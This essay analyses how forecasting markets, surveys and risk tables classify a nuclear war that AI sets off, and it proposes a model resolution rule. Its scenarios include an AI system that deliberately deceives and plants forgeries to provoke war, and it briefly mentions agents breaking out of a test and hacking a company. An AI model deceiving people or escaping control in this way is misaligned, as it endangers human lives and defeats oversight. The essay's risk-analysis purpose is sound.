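Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* offers four answers: nuclear, AI, pandemic and climate. If AI instigates one of the other disasters, the market resolves equally to AI and to the "primary source of human cost". The false-warning war would therefore resolve half to AI and half to nuclear. This is the only rule here written for a case where the trigger and the means differ, and it keeps the total at 100 percent. But the equal split doesn't measure how much AI contributed, since AI gets 50 percent whether its false alarm was the only thing that could have started the war or one of several.

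Other questions require a single cause. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* resolves to the "primary cause" according to a consensus of authoritative sources, or to "not applicable" if no consensus emerges. Historians have argued about the causes of the First World War for more than a century, so "not applicable" seems a likely result for any war.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models to suppose that AI had caused human extinction or permanent disempowerment and to pick the primary cause from four options: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. It gives automated warfare in which accidents "spiral out of control" as an example of an AI race. The false-warning war would probably also count as an AI race, although it might equally be an organisational failure. The war over AI fits the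 AI race option too, so the same answer could cover both a war in which AI malfunctioned and a war in which AI did nothing.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also wanted mutually exclusive outcomes, and separated extinctions that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse. This is a sensible way to divide AI catastrophes, but it doesn't help to separate them from nuclear ones, because an AI system could use nuclear weapons in any of the three categories.

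The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on the forecasting site Metaculus includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". *Probability of AI caused disaster* quotes the site's definition: a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The word "deployment" probably excludes a war over an unfinished AI system. "Principally" is harder to apply because it requires forecasters to rank causes. If an AI system's false report led to a nuclear launch order, they could rank either the report or the order first.

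### Excluding human decisions

Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is "merely" a tool or assistant, and gives war as an example. That rules out the false-warning and crisis-advice chains. In the instigation chain, AI is much more than a tool, but people still decide to launch and the result is a war.

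The same market excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them, presumably to keep ordinary negligence out of a question about rogue AI. But this rule might also exclude the war in the instigation chain if the developer had released its system after seeing it deceive testers, while the same war might count if the developer had been more careful.

In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives*, the incident must be a "direct consequence" of what the AI decided, did or produced, and must not have happened without it. "Direct" is meant quite loosely. One example is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, so deaths can count as direct even when they result from other people's decisions. Another is a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators didn't intend and that would not have happened under manual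 control.

The market's creator has made further rulings in the comments. The creator considers an incident a "clear YES" if people failed to check an AI's work although their contract required it, but would hesitate to blame the AI if a person had reviewed and edited its faulty code before submitting it. The officers in the false-warning chain fall between these cases, because they looked at the report but had no independent way to check it. The market also excludes simple narrow-purpose machine-learning models, which might rule out a missile classifier regardless of how many people it killed.

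Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* takes almost the opposite approach to human decisions. If people use AI as a tool, the question still resolves to the organisation that built it, unless the AI's part was trivial. If an AI system built or improved the one that did the killing, the question resolves to the maker of the last human-designed system in the chain. If several AI systems act together, it resolves to every organisation whose system was a "necessary" contributor. Like the but-for test, this last rule has trouble with overdetermination. If three companies each supplied a sensor that gave a false alarm, and any two of the alarms would have been enough to cause the disaster, no company would be responsible.

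### The rules applied to the four chains

The table assumes that each war kills enough people, quickly enough, to meet every threshold, and that any company involved is large enough. It covers only what each rule requires of the cause, so a war marked yes under CX50, HS40 or PV50 could still fail that rule's other conditions.

| Rule | False-warning | Instigation | Crisis-advice | War-over-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
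| Tournament, nuclear | Yes: nuclear weapons kill | Yes: nuclear weapons kill | Yes: nuclear weapons kill | Yes: nuclear weapons kill |
| Tournament, AI | Yes: no launch without the report | Yes: no war without the forgeries | Unclear: war may have been fairly likely anyway | Unclear: is a feared programme "involved"? |
| CX50 | Yes: nobody intended the deaths at home | Yes: the operators intended none of it | Unclear: "cause" has no definition | No: AI systems did nothing |
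| HB30, incident route | Unclear: an official must blame the AI | No: a private company ran the AI | Unclear: an official must blame the AI | No: no government AI caused a launch |
| HS40 | No: a ministry used the AI | Yes: a company's AI started it | No: governments used the AI | No: a state chose to bomb |
| PV50 | Yes, if a model's error isn't just human error | Yes: the system chose to deceive | Unclear: AI may not be "the" cause | No: AI systems did nothing |
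| JC70 | No: not a biological weapon | No: not a biological weapon | No: not a biological weapon | No: not a biological weapon |
| Metaculus | Unclear: was AI the principal cause? | Yes: the deception drove both launches | Unclear: the crisis came first | No: nobody had deployed the system |
| Manifold, next disaster | Half: AI set off a nuclear disaster | Half: AI set off a nuclear disaster | Unclear: did AI start the war or worsen it? | No: leaders started it |
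| Manifold, rogue AI | No: AI was a tool | Unclear: not a tool, but still a war | No: AI was an assistant | No: human decision |
| Manifold, $1 billion | Unclear: people reviewed the report, and the model may be too narrow | Yes: AI planned and led it | Unclear: AI only advised | No: AI decided nothing |

The instigation chain gets the most yeses because its AI system comes closest to what people imagine when they write questions about AI disasters. No rule about AI gives the war-over-AI chain a clear yes. A funder who used these questions to estimate how much danger AI adds would probably leave out wars over AI, however likely they became.

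### How long a cause has to work, and how long people take to die

Time limits can change a result as much as causal wording. The tournament counted a catastrophe if it killed a tenth of humanity within five years, which leaves time for famine deaths that would continue for several harvests after a nuclear war. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur in less than three months. It would not count a war that killed 3 percent of humanity in its first weeks and starved another 10 percent at a steady rate over the next two years.

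The tournament's five-year period also has to end before the question's deadline. If a war began in November 2029 and most of its victims starved in 2031, the correct answer would be no for the 2030 deadline and yes for the 2050 deadline.

Metaculus uses a 10 percent fall in the human population instead of a count of deaths. Births continue during a catastrophe, so a war that killed 11 percent of humanity over five years could meet the tournament's threshold but not Metaculus's.

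The tournament requires that AI be involved within a year before "the event", which limits how far back anyone has to trace the causes. "The event" must mean the start of the war, not each death, because otherwise the rule would exclude many of the famine deaths that the nuclear version explicitly includes. A year is long enough to cover the false-warning and crisis-advice chains. But if a government had used an AI system three years earlier to draft a policy of launching on the first warning, the rule would exclude the policy even if it was the main reason for the war.

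Dates are also easy to get wrong. HS40 is filed under 2040, but its deadline for the first disaster is 2045 and it resolves in 2050. A second copy in the same report gives that deadline as 2040.

### Who settles the question?

Most of the careful rules ultimately rely on a panel of experts. The tournament would appoint one if reasonable people disagreed about whether the event had occurred. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council" and notes that this helps only if there is a council willing to make the effort.

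Relying on a panel is better than relying on one official's statement because a panel can weigh conflicting evidence. But the panel still needs evidence, and after a nuclear war most of the useful records may be gone or secret. Even for a single missile strike, the one on Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings nine months later. A question that must resolve within weeks of a war will resolve based on what governments choose to say.

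The other difficulty is what to do when the panel is unsure. Under the $1 billion rule, the creator planned to declare borderline years not applicable, which cancels every bet. One user objected that this would take back fair profits, and proposed resolving to a percentage. The creator was willing to consider 50 percent but thought anything finer would be too subjective. That worry is reasonable when one person decides, but weaker if seven people each give a probability and the question resolves to the median, since one eccentric member can't move the result far.

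### Questions that nobody may survive to settle

A bet on a catastrophe pays only if the bettor and the market both survive it. One user of the market about the next disaster suspected that this made the odds for nuclear war and AI too low.

The effect could be large. Suppose everyone agrees that a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that a bettor would survive it to collect only a third of the time. In the futures where she can spend her winnings, the catastrophe happens with probability 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 90), or about 3.6 percent. If she cares only about money, she will pay at most about 3.6 pence for a bet that returns a pound if the catastrophe happens. She would pay nothing for a bet on extinction, because she could never collect.

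Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, commented on the 5 percent market that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everybody. The market is therefore about a narrower event, in which AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold keeps running. Yudkowsky thought the most likely version was someone using AI to cause a pandemic, and asked whether that would count. The market has no detailed rules that settle this.

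The tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions were closest got the best scores. The organisers can calculate these scores as soon as the forecasts are in, so nobody has to wait or survive until 2100. If the others are trying to be accurate, the easiest way to predict their forecasts may be to work out the right answer.

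Knowing the other forecasters well may also help someone score highly. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People with high scores also gave lower estimates of the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This could mean they were wrong about AI, or only that they misjudged their colleagues' views.

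There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well at short-range forecasting, but short-range skill may not reveal much about the long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

Reciprocal scoring can't fix an unclear rule either. If most participants assume that a nuclear war started by AI counts as "nuclear", someone who reads the definition carefully and counts it under AI will predict the others' forecasts badly, and so score worse than participants who share the common misreading.

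To avoid this problem, McCaslin and colleagues instead propose asking about smaller, nearer-term events that bear on the larger one. People will still be around to settle whether a government has put AI into its launch protocol by 2030. But the answer would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved. The superforecasters estimated that HB30 would resolve less than 1 percent of it.

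### A model rule

The following rule is for questions such as "Will there be an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050?" It classifies each catastrophe under one heading, based on its means, and adds a separate label for AI's role if AI had one.

1. A catastrophe is a connected series of events that kills at least 10 million people within five years, including deaths from the hunger, disease and cold that follow.
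2. Its heading is whatever killed the most people, such as nuclear weapons.
3. It is also AI-caused if the deaths would not have reached 10 million without particular outputs or actions of one or more AI systems, during the catastrophe or in the five years before it. An accurate warning of a real attack does not count.
4. To judge this, the panel imagines that the AI systems had not produced those outputs or taken those actions, and that people and other software had carried on without them.
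5. It makes no difference that people made later decisions, that other faults would have been enough without the AI's, or that someone else was independently about to start a similar catastrophe.
6. A catastrophe that people started in order to stop, seize or outrun an AI programme is AI-motivated. The programme's test results and demonstrations do not make it AI-caused.
7. An AI system is software that learned most of its behaviour from data.
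8. Seven people, named with replacements before the question opens, each publish a probability for each label within three years of the ten-millionth death. The question resolves to the median.
9. If fewer than four can do so in time, the question is void, and forecasters keep what they have earned from yearly reciprocal scoring.

The threshold of 10 million deaths is lower than the tournament's, which is now more than 800 million and would exclude a nuclear war that killed 300 million people. A lower threshold also makes it more likely that a panel will survive. Five years is long enough to include deaths from famine.

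The heading and the label are separate because a catastrophe's means and AI's role in it are different facts. If the two were mutually exclusive, the question writer would have to decide whether a nuclear war started by a false alarm counts as nuclear or AI-caused. Splitting the result between them would mean inventing the proportions.

The third clause refers to the number of deaths rather than the start of the conflict so that it covers AI advice that turned a small clash into a nuclear war. The panel has to name particular outputs because otherwise its members could argue that so much depends on AI that nothing would have happened without it. Without the exception for accurate warnings, a country's response to a real but limited attack could count as AI-caused because an AI had correctly detected the attack. The five-year limit is arbitrary, but it allows for slow deception and stops the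 panel from tracing the war back to remote causes.

The comparison in the fourth clause avoids the confusion over an AI that "could have failed". It also lets the panel consider whether human advisers or older software would have given the same advice in the AI's place, in which case the AI made no difference.

The fifth clause is needed because leaders give the launch order in all four chains, so a rule that excluded human decisions would exclude almost every war. The rest of the clause covers overdetermination and preemption. If an AI-run sensor and two ordinary ones all give false alarms, the AI's alarm still counts. So does an AI false alarm that leads to a launch an hour before a reckless general would have ordered one anyway. A forecaster interested only in how much risk AI adds might prefer to leave out such cases.

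Wars over AI get their own label because a more reliable AI system wouldn't prevent them. The definition of AI includes a narrow missile classifier. It excludes the training scenario that caused the 1979 false alarm, and probably MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software behind two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. People will still disagree about whether software that mixes learned and hand-written parts counts as AI.

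Here is how the rule would treat the four wars, assuming that each kills more than 10 million people.

In the false-warning chain, the catastrophe falls under the nuclear heading, and the panel would examine the AI model's report. If the logs survive and show that the officers and the head of state relied on that report, the panel's median estimate should be close to 100 percent. If the logs are gone and the AI is only the most likely of several explanations, the question might resolve to 70 percent, which reflects the uncertainty better than a yes would.

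The war in the instigation chain also counts as nuclear and AI-caused, even though both governments chose to launch. If the system had been planting forgeries for six years, the panel would ignore those from the first year, but the war almost certainly would not have happened without the later ones either.

The crisis-advice chain counts as nuclear, and whether it also gets the second label depends on the evidence. If AI advisers had raised the risk of war in similar crises from 2 to 6 percent, the panel could start from 67 percent. It should go lower if a draft order to bomb the airfields predates the AI's recommendation, and higher if a cautious cabinet changed its mind after four days of advice. The fifth clause doesn't apply to the cabinet's own earlier decision, because that isn't someone else's independent plan.

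In the war-over-AI chain, the war is labelled nuclear and AI-motivated, and the probability that it counts as AI-caused is near zero. That probability would rise if an AI system also contributed during the fighting. For example, if the rival's air-defence software mistook the raid on the data centres for a nuclear attack and the rival launched because of that mistake, the war would be labelled both AI-motivated and AI-caused.

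## Counting AI-triggered war in estimates of total risk

Suppose an analyst knows exactly how likely each kind of catastrophe is this century. There is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe without nuclear war, a 3 percent chance of a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, and a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that an AI system sets off. At most one of these will happen, so the total risk is 6 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

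The analyst now has to publish a table with one row for AI and one for nuclear war, and there are at least four ways to fill it in.

| Where the AI-triggered war goes | AI | Nuclear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both headings | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Under its means, nuclear weapons | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Under its trigger, AI | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Half under each | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6% |

The second and third lines describe the same world, but a reader would conclude from the second that nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as AI catastrophe, and from the third that they are equally likely.

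Both figures in the first line are correct, since AI has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and nuclear weapons have a 4 percent chance. The mistake is to add them without subtracting the 1 percent that appears in both. The error grows with the overlap. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the nuclear risk instead of a quarter, the figures would be 5 percent for AI and 4 percent for nuclear weapons, and their sum of 9 percent would overstate the actual total of 6 percent by half.

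Sorting catastrophes by means avoids double counting only if each catastrophe has one means. According to RAND's 2025 extinction study, as quoted by The Sociable, a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together". If an AI system used both nuclear weapons and a pathogen, the catastrophe would again belong in two rows unless the analyst had a rule for choosing between them.

### What the 2022 tournament's medians can't show

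The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined its categories so that an AI-triggered nuclear war counts as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded accidental detonations from the nuclear questions, but not intentional launches in response to a false alarm. Teams with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses. A forecaster who expected AI to produce more false alarms therefore had a reason to raise both the AI and the nuclear estimate.

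These were the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Any catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any extinction | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasters last updated them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and AI then improved much faster than they expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. In 2024 the institute published newer estimates of nuclear risk, using a lower threshold of 10 million deaths by 2045. The median estimate was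 5 percent among nuclear experts and 1 percent among superforecasters.

The experts' figures for the risk of catastrophe are 12 percent from AI, 8 percent from nuclear weapons and 20 percent in total. The AI and nuclear risks seem to overlap, because their sum equals the total and leaves nothing for pandemics. If one person gave these three figures and also saw a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic pandemic unrelated to AI or nuclear weapons, that person would have to believe in an overlap of at least 3 percentage points.

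But these figures don't come from one person. The AI figure is the median among AI experts, the nuclear figure is the median among 13 nuclear experts, and the total is for experts in general. Even if the same people had answered every question, the medians would not have to add up. Suppose three forecasters believe that AI and nuclear weapons are the only dangers, and that there is no overlap between them:

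| | AI | Nuclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Third forecaster | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Adding the medians and subtracting the total would give an overlap of 5 points, though none of the three believes there is any overlap. Means do add up (3.3 + 3.3 = 6.7, after rounding), but a few very high answers can dominate a mean.

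The institute could learn more from each forecaster's own answers. If someone's AI and nuclear estimates add up to more than their estimate for all causes, the overlap between the two must be at least as large as the excess for their answers to be consistent. But that overlap could include more than AI-triggered war, because an AI catastrophe in 2040 and an unrelated nuclear war in 2070 would also count under both headings by 2100. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of both is about 1 percent using the experts' medians (0.12 × 0.08), which is as large as the whole AI-triggered risk in the invented example. It would be simpler to ask forecasters how likely it is that an AI system would have set off a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened.

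### Why severity goes with the means

Putting AI-triggered war in the AI row can also mislead readers about how deadly it would be. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the concept, explains that people can compare existential risks by probability alone because they assume all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. This assumption fails for the tournament's catastrophes, which range from killing a tenth of humanity to killing everyone.

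Dividing the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts implies that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes end in extinction, compared with about 2 percent of nuclear ones. Dividing medians is as rough as adding them, but the gap is large. Suppose an analyst moves a 1 percent chance of AI-triggered nuclear war into the AI row and applies the AI ratio to the whole row. This adds 0.18 percentage points of extinction risk, while the nuclear ratio would add 0.02. The death toll depends mostly on the weapons, so an analyst who sorts catastrophes by trigger should still estimate deaths according to how people are killed.

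### Metaculus's shares by cause

The Ragnarök series on Metaculus has more recent forecasts of each cause's share of any global catastrophe. In June 2026, forecasters gave AI 25 percent. In November 2025, they had given nuclear war 22 percent and human-made climate change or geoengineering 10 percent. These three shares add up to 57 percent, which leaves 43 percent for engineered pathogens, natural pandemics, nanotechnology and everything else.

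The shares for all causes need not sum to 100 percent, because each is the median answer to a separate question with its own forecasters (468 for AI and 272 for nuclear war). The AI question counts only catastrophes that result "principally" from AI, which should keep most AI-triggered wars from being counted twice. But a forecaster could still count a war set off by a false AI warning as resulting principally from AI and also as a catastrophe due to nuclear war. If everyone did this in the invented example, AI's share would be 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent, and the nuclear share would be 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent.

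This problem is probably smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. The middle half of them gave nuclear war shares from 12 to 38 percent, a range of 26 points. In the example, moving AI-triggered war in or out of the nuclear row changes that row's share by only 17 points, even though AI-triggered war makes up a quarter of all nuclear risk there. Forecasts also changed over time. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the site's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, weighted by forecasters' track records, rose from 3.06 to 6.16 percent, and its estimate for a nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87 to 2.86 percent.

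### Two ways to ask researchers about extinction

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a causal question can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in January 2024, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome.

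The median estimate was 10 percent for extinction from losing control of AI and 5 percent for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording about losing control may have made extinction seem more plausible by bringing a specific scenario to mind. The doubling also exaggerates the difference, because people tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10 percent, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means were closer, at about 19 percent for losing control and 16 percent for AI advances in general.

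Neither version specifies whether AI has to kill people directly. If a false AI warning led to a nuclear war that permanently ended civilisation, the war would fit the first version. It would fit the second less well, because the model would have made a mistake without escaping anyone's control. The instigation chain would fit both. A careful respondent who worried about false alarms should therefore have given a lower estimate for the second version.

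A broader question about whether the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad" has produced steadier answers. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5 percent in 2016 and 2022, and 2 percent in a slightly different survey in 2019. The median was 5 percent again in the 2023 survey. Members of the public seem much more sensitive to how a question is asked. In one comparison connected with the tournament, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the format and the example probabilities changed. Compared with that effect, the choice of which row to count AI-triggered war in is a minor source of error.

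### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) offers a way to measure AI's whole effect on risk without first deciding whether to count an AI-triggered nuclear war under AI or nuclear war. Ord estimates the chance over the next hundred years of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The book's main table lists the chance as about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 in total.

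Ord borrowed a second kind of measure from research on global health. Health statisticians sort ill health by disease, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking isn't a disease, so it has no row in the first table, but it contributes to many of the rows. Ord calls the equivalent for existential catastrophe a risk factor and measures it like this:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

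War between great powers is Ord's main example. It has no row of its own in his table because such a war would not necessarily destroy humanity's future. But Ord thinks removing the danger of great-power war this century might cut total existential risk by as much as a tenth. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points in the nuclear row. Presumably most of the difference comes from rivalry and war increasing other risks, such as those from AI and engineered pathogens.

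In the invented example, removing AI would lower the total risk from 6 to 3 percent, so AI contributes 3 percentage points. Removing nuclear weapons would lower it from 6 to 2 percent, so they contribute 4 points. These figures also appear in the double-counted table, but they are correct here because each measures the effect of removing one cause. Like attributable fractions, they need not add up to the total.

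That calculation assumes that removing AI would leave the other 3 percent unchanged, but removing it could raise or lower that figure. AI might also catch false alarms that would otherwise start wars. If this prevents 0.4 points of nuclear risk, total risk without AI would be 3.4 percent, and AI's contribution would be 2.6 points. But fear of a rival's AI might make some wars more likely even though no AI system sets them off. If 0.5 points of the "nuclear war without AI" row depended on that fear, and nothing else changed, removing AI would lower total risk by 3.5 points.

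As with the but-for test, the answer also depends on whether we compare the current risk with the risk if there were no AI or if AI never malfunctioned. Great-power war is easier to assess because its minimum is obviously no war.

When risks are large, the benefit of removing one also depends on the size of the others. Suppose two independent dangers have a 90 percent and a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, for a total of 91 percent. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by 1 point, because the other would probably destroy humanity anyway. Removing the larger one lowers it by 81 points. The larger danger is nine times as likely, but removing it does 81 times as much good. The philosopher Adam Elga, who has worked on this problem, agrees that this effect is small when all the risks are close to zero, and says that Ord makes the same point. If the two dangers had chances of 3 and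 4 percent, removing the first would lower the total by 2.88 points instead of 3.

For existential catastrophes, counting AI-triggered war as AI risk hardly changes the AI estimate. Ord puts the risk at 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. Even if AI would cause half of that nuclear risk, moving that half to AI would raise the AI estimate only to 10.05 percent. It would halve the nuclear estimate to 0.05 percent, but these are rough estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

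Risk tables can also mix the two kinds of measure. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several estimates of extinction or existential risk from nuclear war, noting that each is for a slightly different outcome. The highest, 1.58 percent, is for nuclear risk's contribution to total existential risk, while Ord's 0.1 percent is for existential catastrophe "via nuclear war". Much of this sixteenfold gap may be disagreement, but some of it could come from counting indirect effects in only one of the figures.

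### RAND's 2024 assessment

Willis and colleagues at RAND avoided double counting by not giving AI a probability. They wrote their assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security after a 2022 law required the government to assess six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. They give probabilities for asteroids and supervolcanoes, where geology and astronomy provide evidence. They call the likelihood for AI "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts can't agree even on the right model. They note that published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

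In their view, AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to pouring petrol on a fire, since it makes existing dangers worse. In the simplest case, a badly designed AI system detonates a nuclear weapon that no human meant to use. They consider this the least likely route from AI to nuclear war. A much more likely route is essentially the false-warning chain. A state might also strike first because it overestimates its AI's ability to find and destroy the other side's weapons.

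RAND's approach suits AI-triggered war because it counts the deaths under nuclear war and still discusses AI's part in causing them. RAND also plots "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from the danger of an uncontrolled general AI. But it gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether AI raises the risk of nuclear war by 1% or doubles it. Willis and colleagues are more sceptical than Ord about AI as a danger in its own right, and found no compelling evidence that it could take power from humanity within 30 years. They wrote that two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which added to the evidence about how AI systems behave when they get out of control.

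The assessment also shows that a label can affect practical planning. It suggests stockpiling food and medical supplies to help survivors of a nuclear war recover, but calls recovery measures for an AI disaster "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. An emergency planner who classified the false-warning war as an AI disaster would find no advice on recovery, although survivors would need the same food whatever had started the war.

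### Do decisions need labels?

If funders knew how much each project would lower total risk, they could ignore labels entirely. Suppose three projects cost the same:

- An independent check on AI missile warnings would halve the 1 percent risk of AI-triggered war, which lowers the total by 0.5 points.
- Giving leaders more time to decide would remove a tenth of the nuclear risk without AI (0.3 points) and 30 percent of the AI-triggered risk (another 0.3), for a total of 0.6 points.
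- Research on controlling AI systems would remove a fifth of the 2 percent risk of other AI catastrophes, or 0.4 points, but do nothing about false alarms.

Giving leaders more time is the best of the three, followed by the independent check and then the research. Moving the AI-triggered war from one row to another can't change this ranking, so the argument against labels is right in principle.

People often express a project's effect as a percentage of a category of risk. Suppose nuclear risk is 4 percent if it includes wars that AI sets off and 3 percent if it doesn't. If a report says that a treaty would "cut nuclear risk by 10 percent", the treaty would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points under the first definition and 0.3 under the second. A funder can't work out the effect without knowing which definition the report used.

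Labels matter even more when nobody knows how effective the projects are. Ord proposes that resources then be divided in proportion to each risk's "contribution to total risk". *A critique of The Precipice* quotes this principle and objects that Ord makes hardly any effort to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. The split also depends on how a funder fills in the table. With $60 million to spend on the invented example, sorting by means gives $20 million to AI and $40 million to nuclear risk. Sorting by trigger gives $30 million to each, so relabeling alone moves $10 million from nuclear risk to AI.

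Separate funders can make a worse mistake. Suppose an AI safety foundation sorts by means and a nuclear foundation sorts by trigger. The first estimates a 2 percent risk in its field and the second estimates 3 percent, and each assumes that the other is dealing with AI-triggered war. Neither pays for the independent check on warnings, even though it would do more good than the research on controlling AI. This can happen even if both foundations have competent staff and accurate estimates. To avoid it, they have to name the overlap so that one of them can take responsibility for it.

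Public debate also needs clear names for these catastrophes. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that confusion over how to define and distinguish AI hazards could make it harder for policymakers to understand the threats. In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". This is reasonable if "AI doom" means machines wiping out humanity. But a reader who counts a nuclear war started by an AI false alarm as an AI catastrophe could take it to mean that such a war is less of a concern than other nuclear wars.

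The easiest way to improve most risk tables would be to add a third row for nuclear war set off by AI. For example, a table could list AI without nuclear war at 2 percent, nuclear war without AI at 3 percent, and nuclear war set off by AI at 1 percent. Readers could then work out the totals under any other way of counting. A table with more causes would need to be selective, since six causes make 15 pairs. The analyst could list only the overlaps large enough to change someone's decision.
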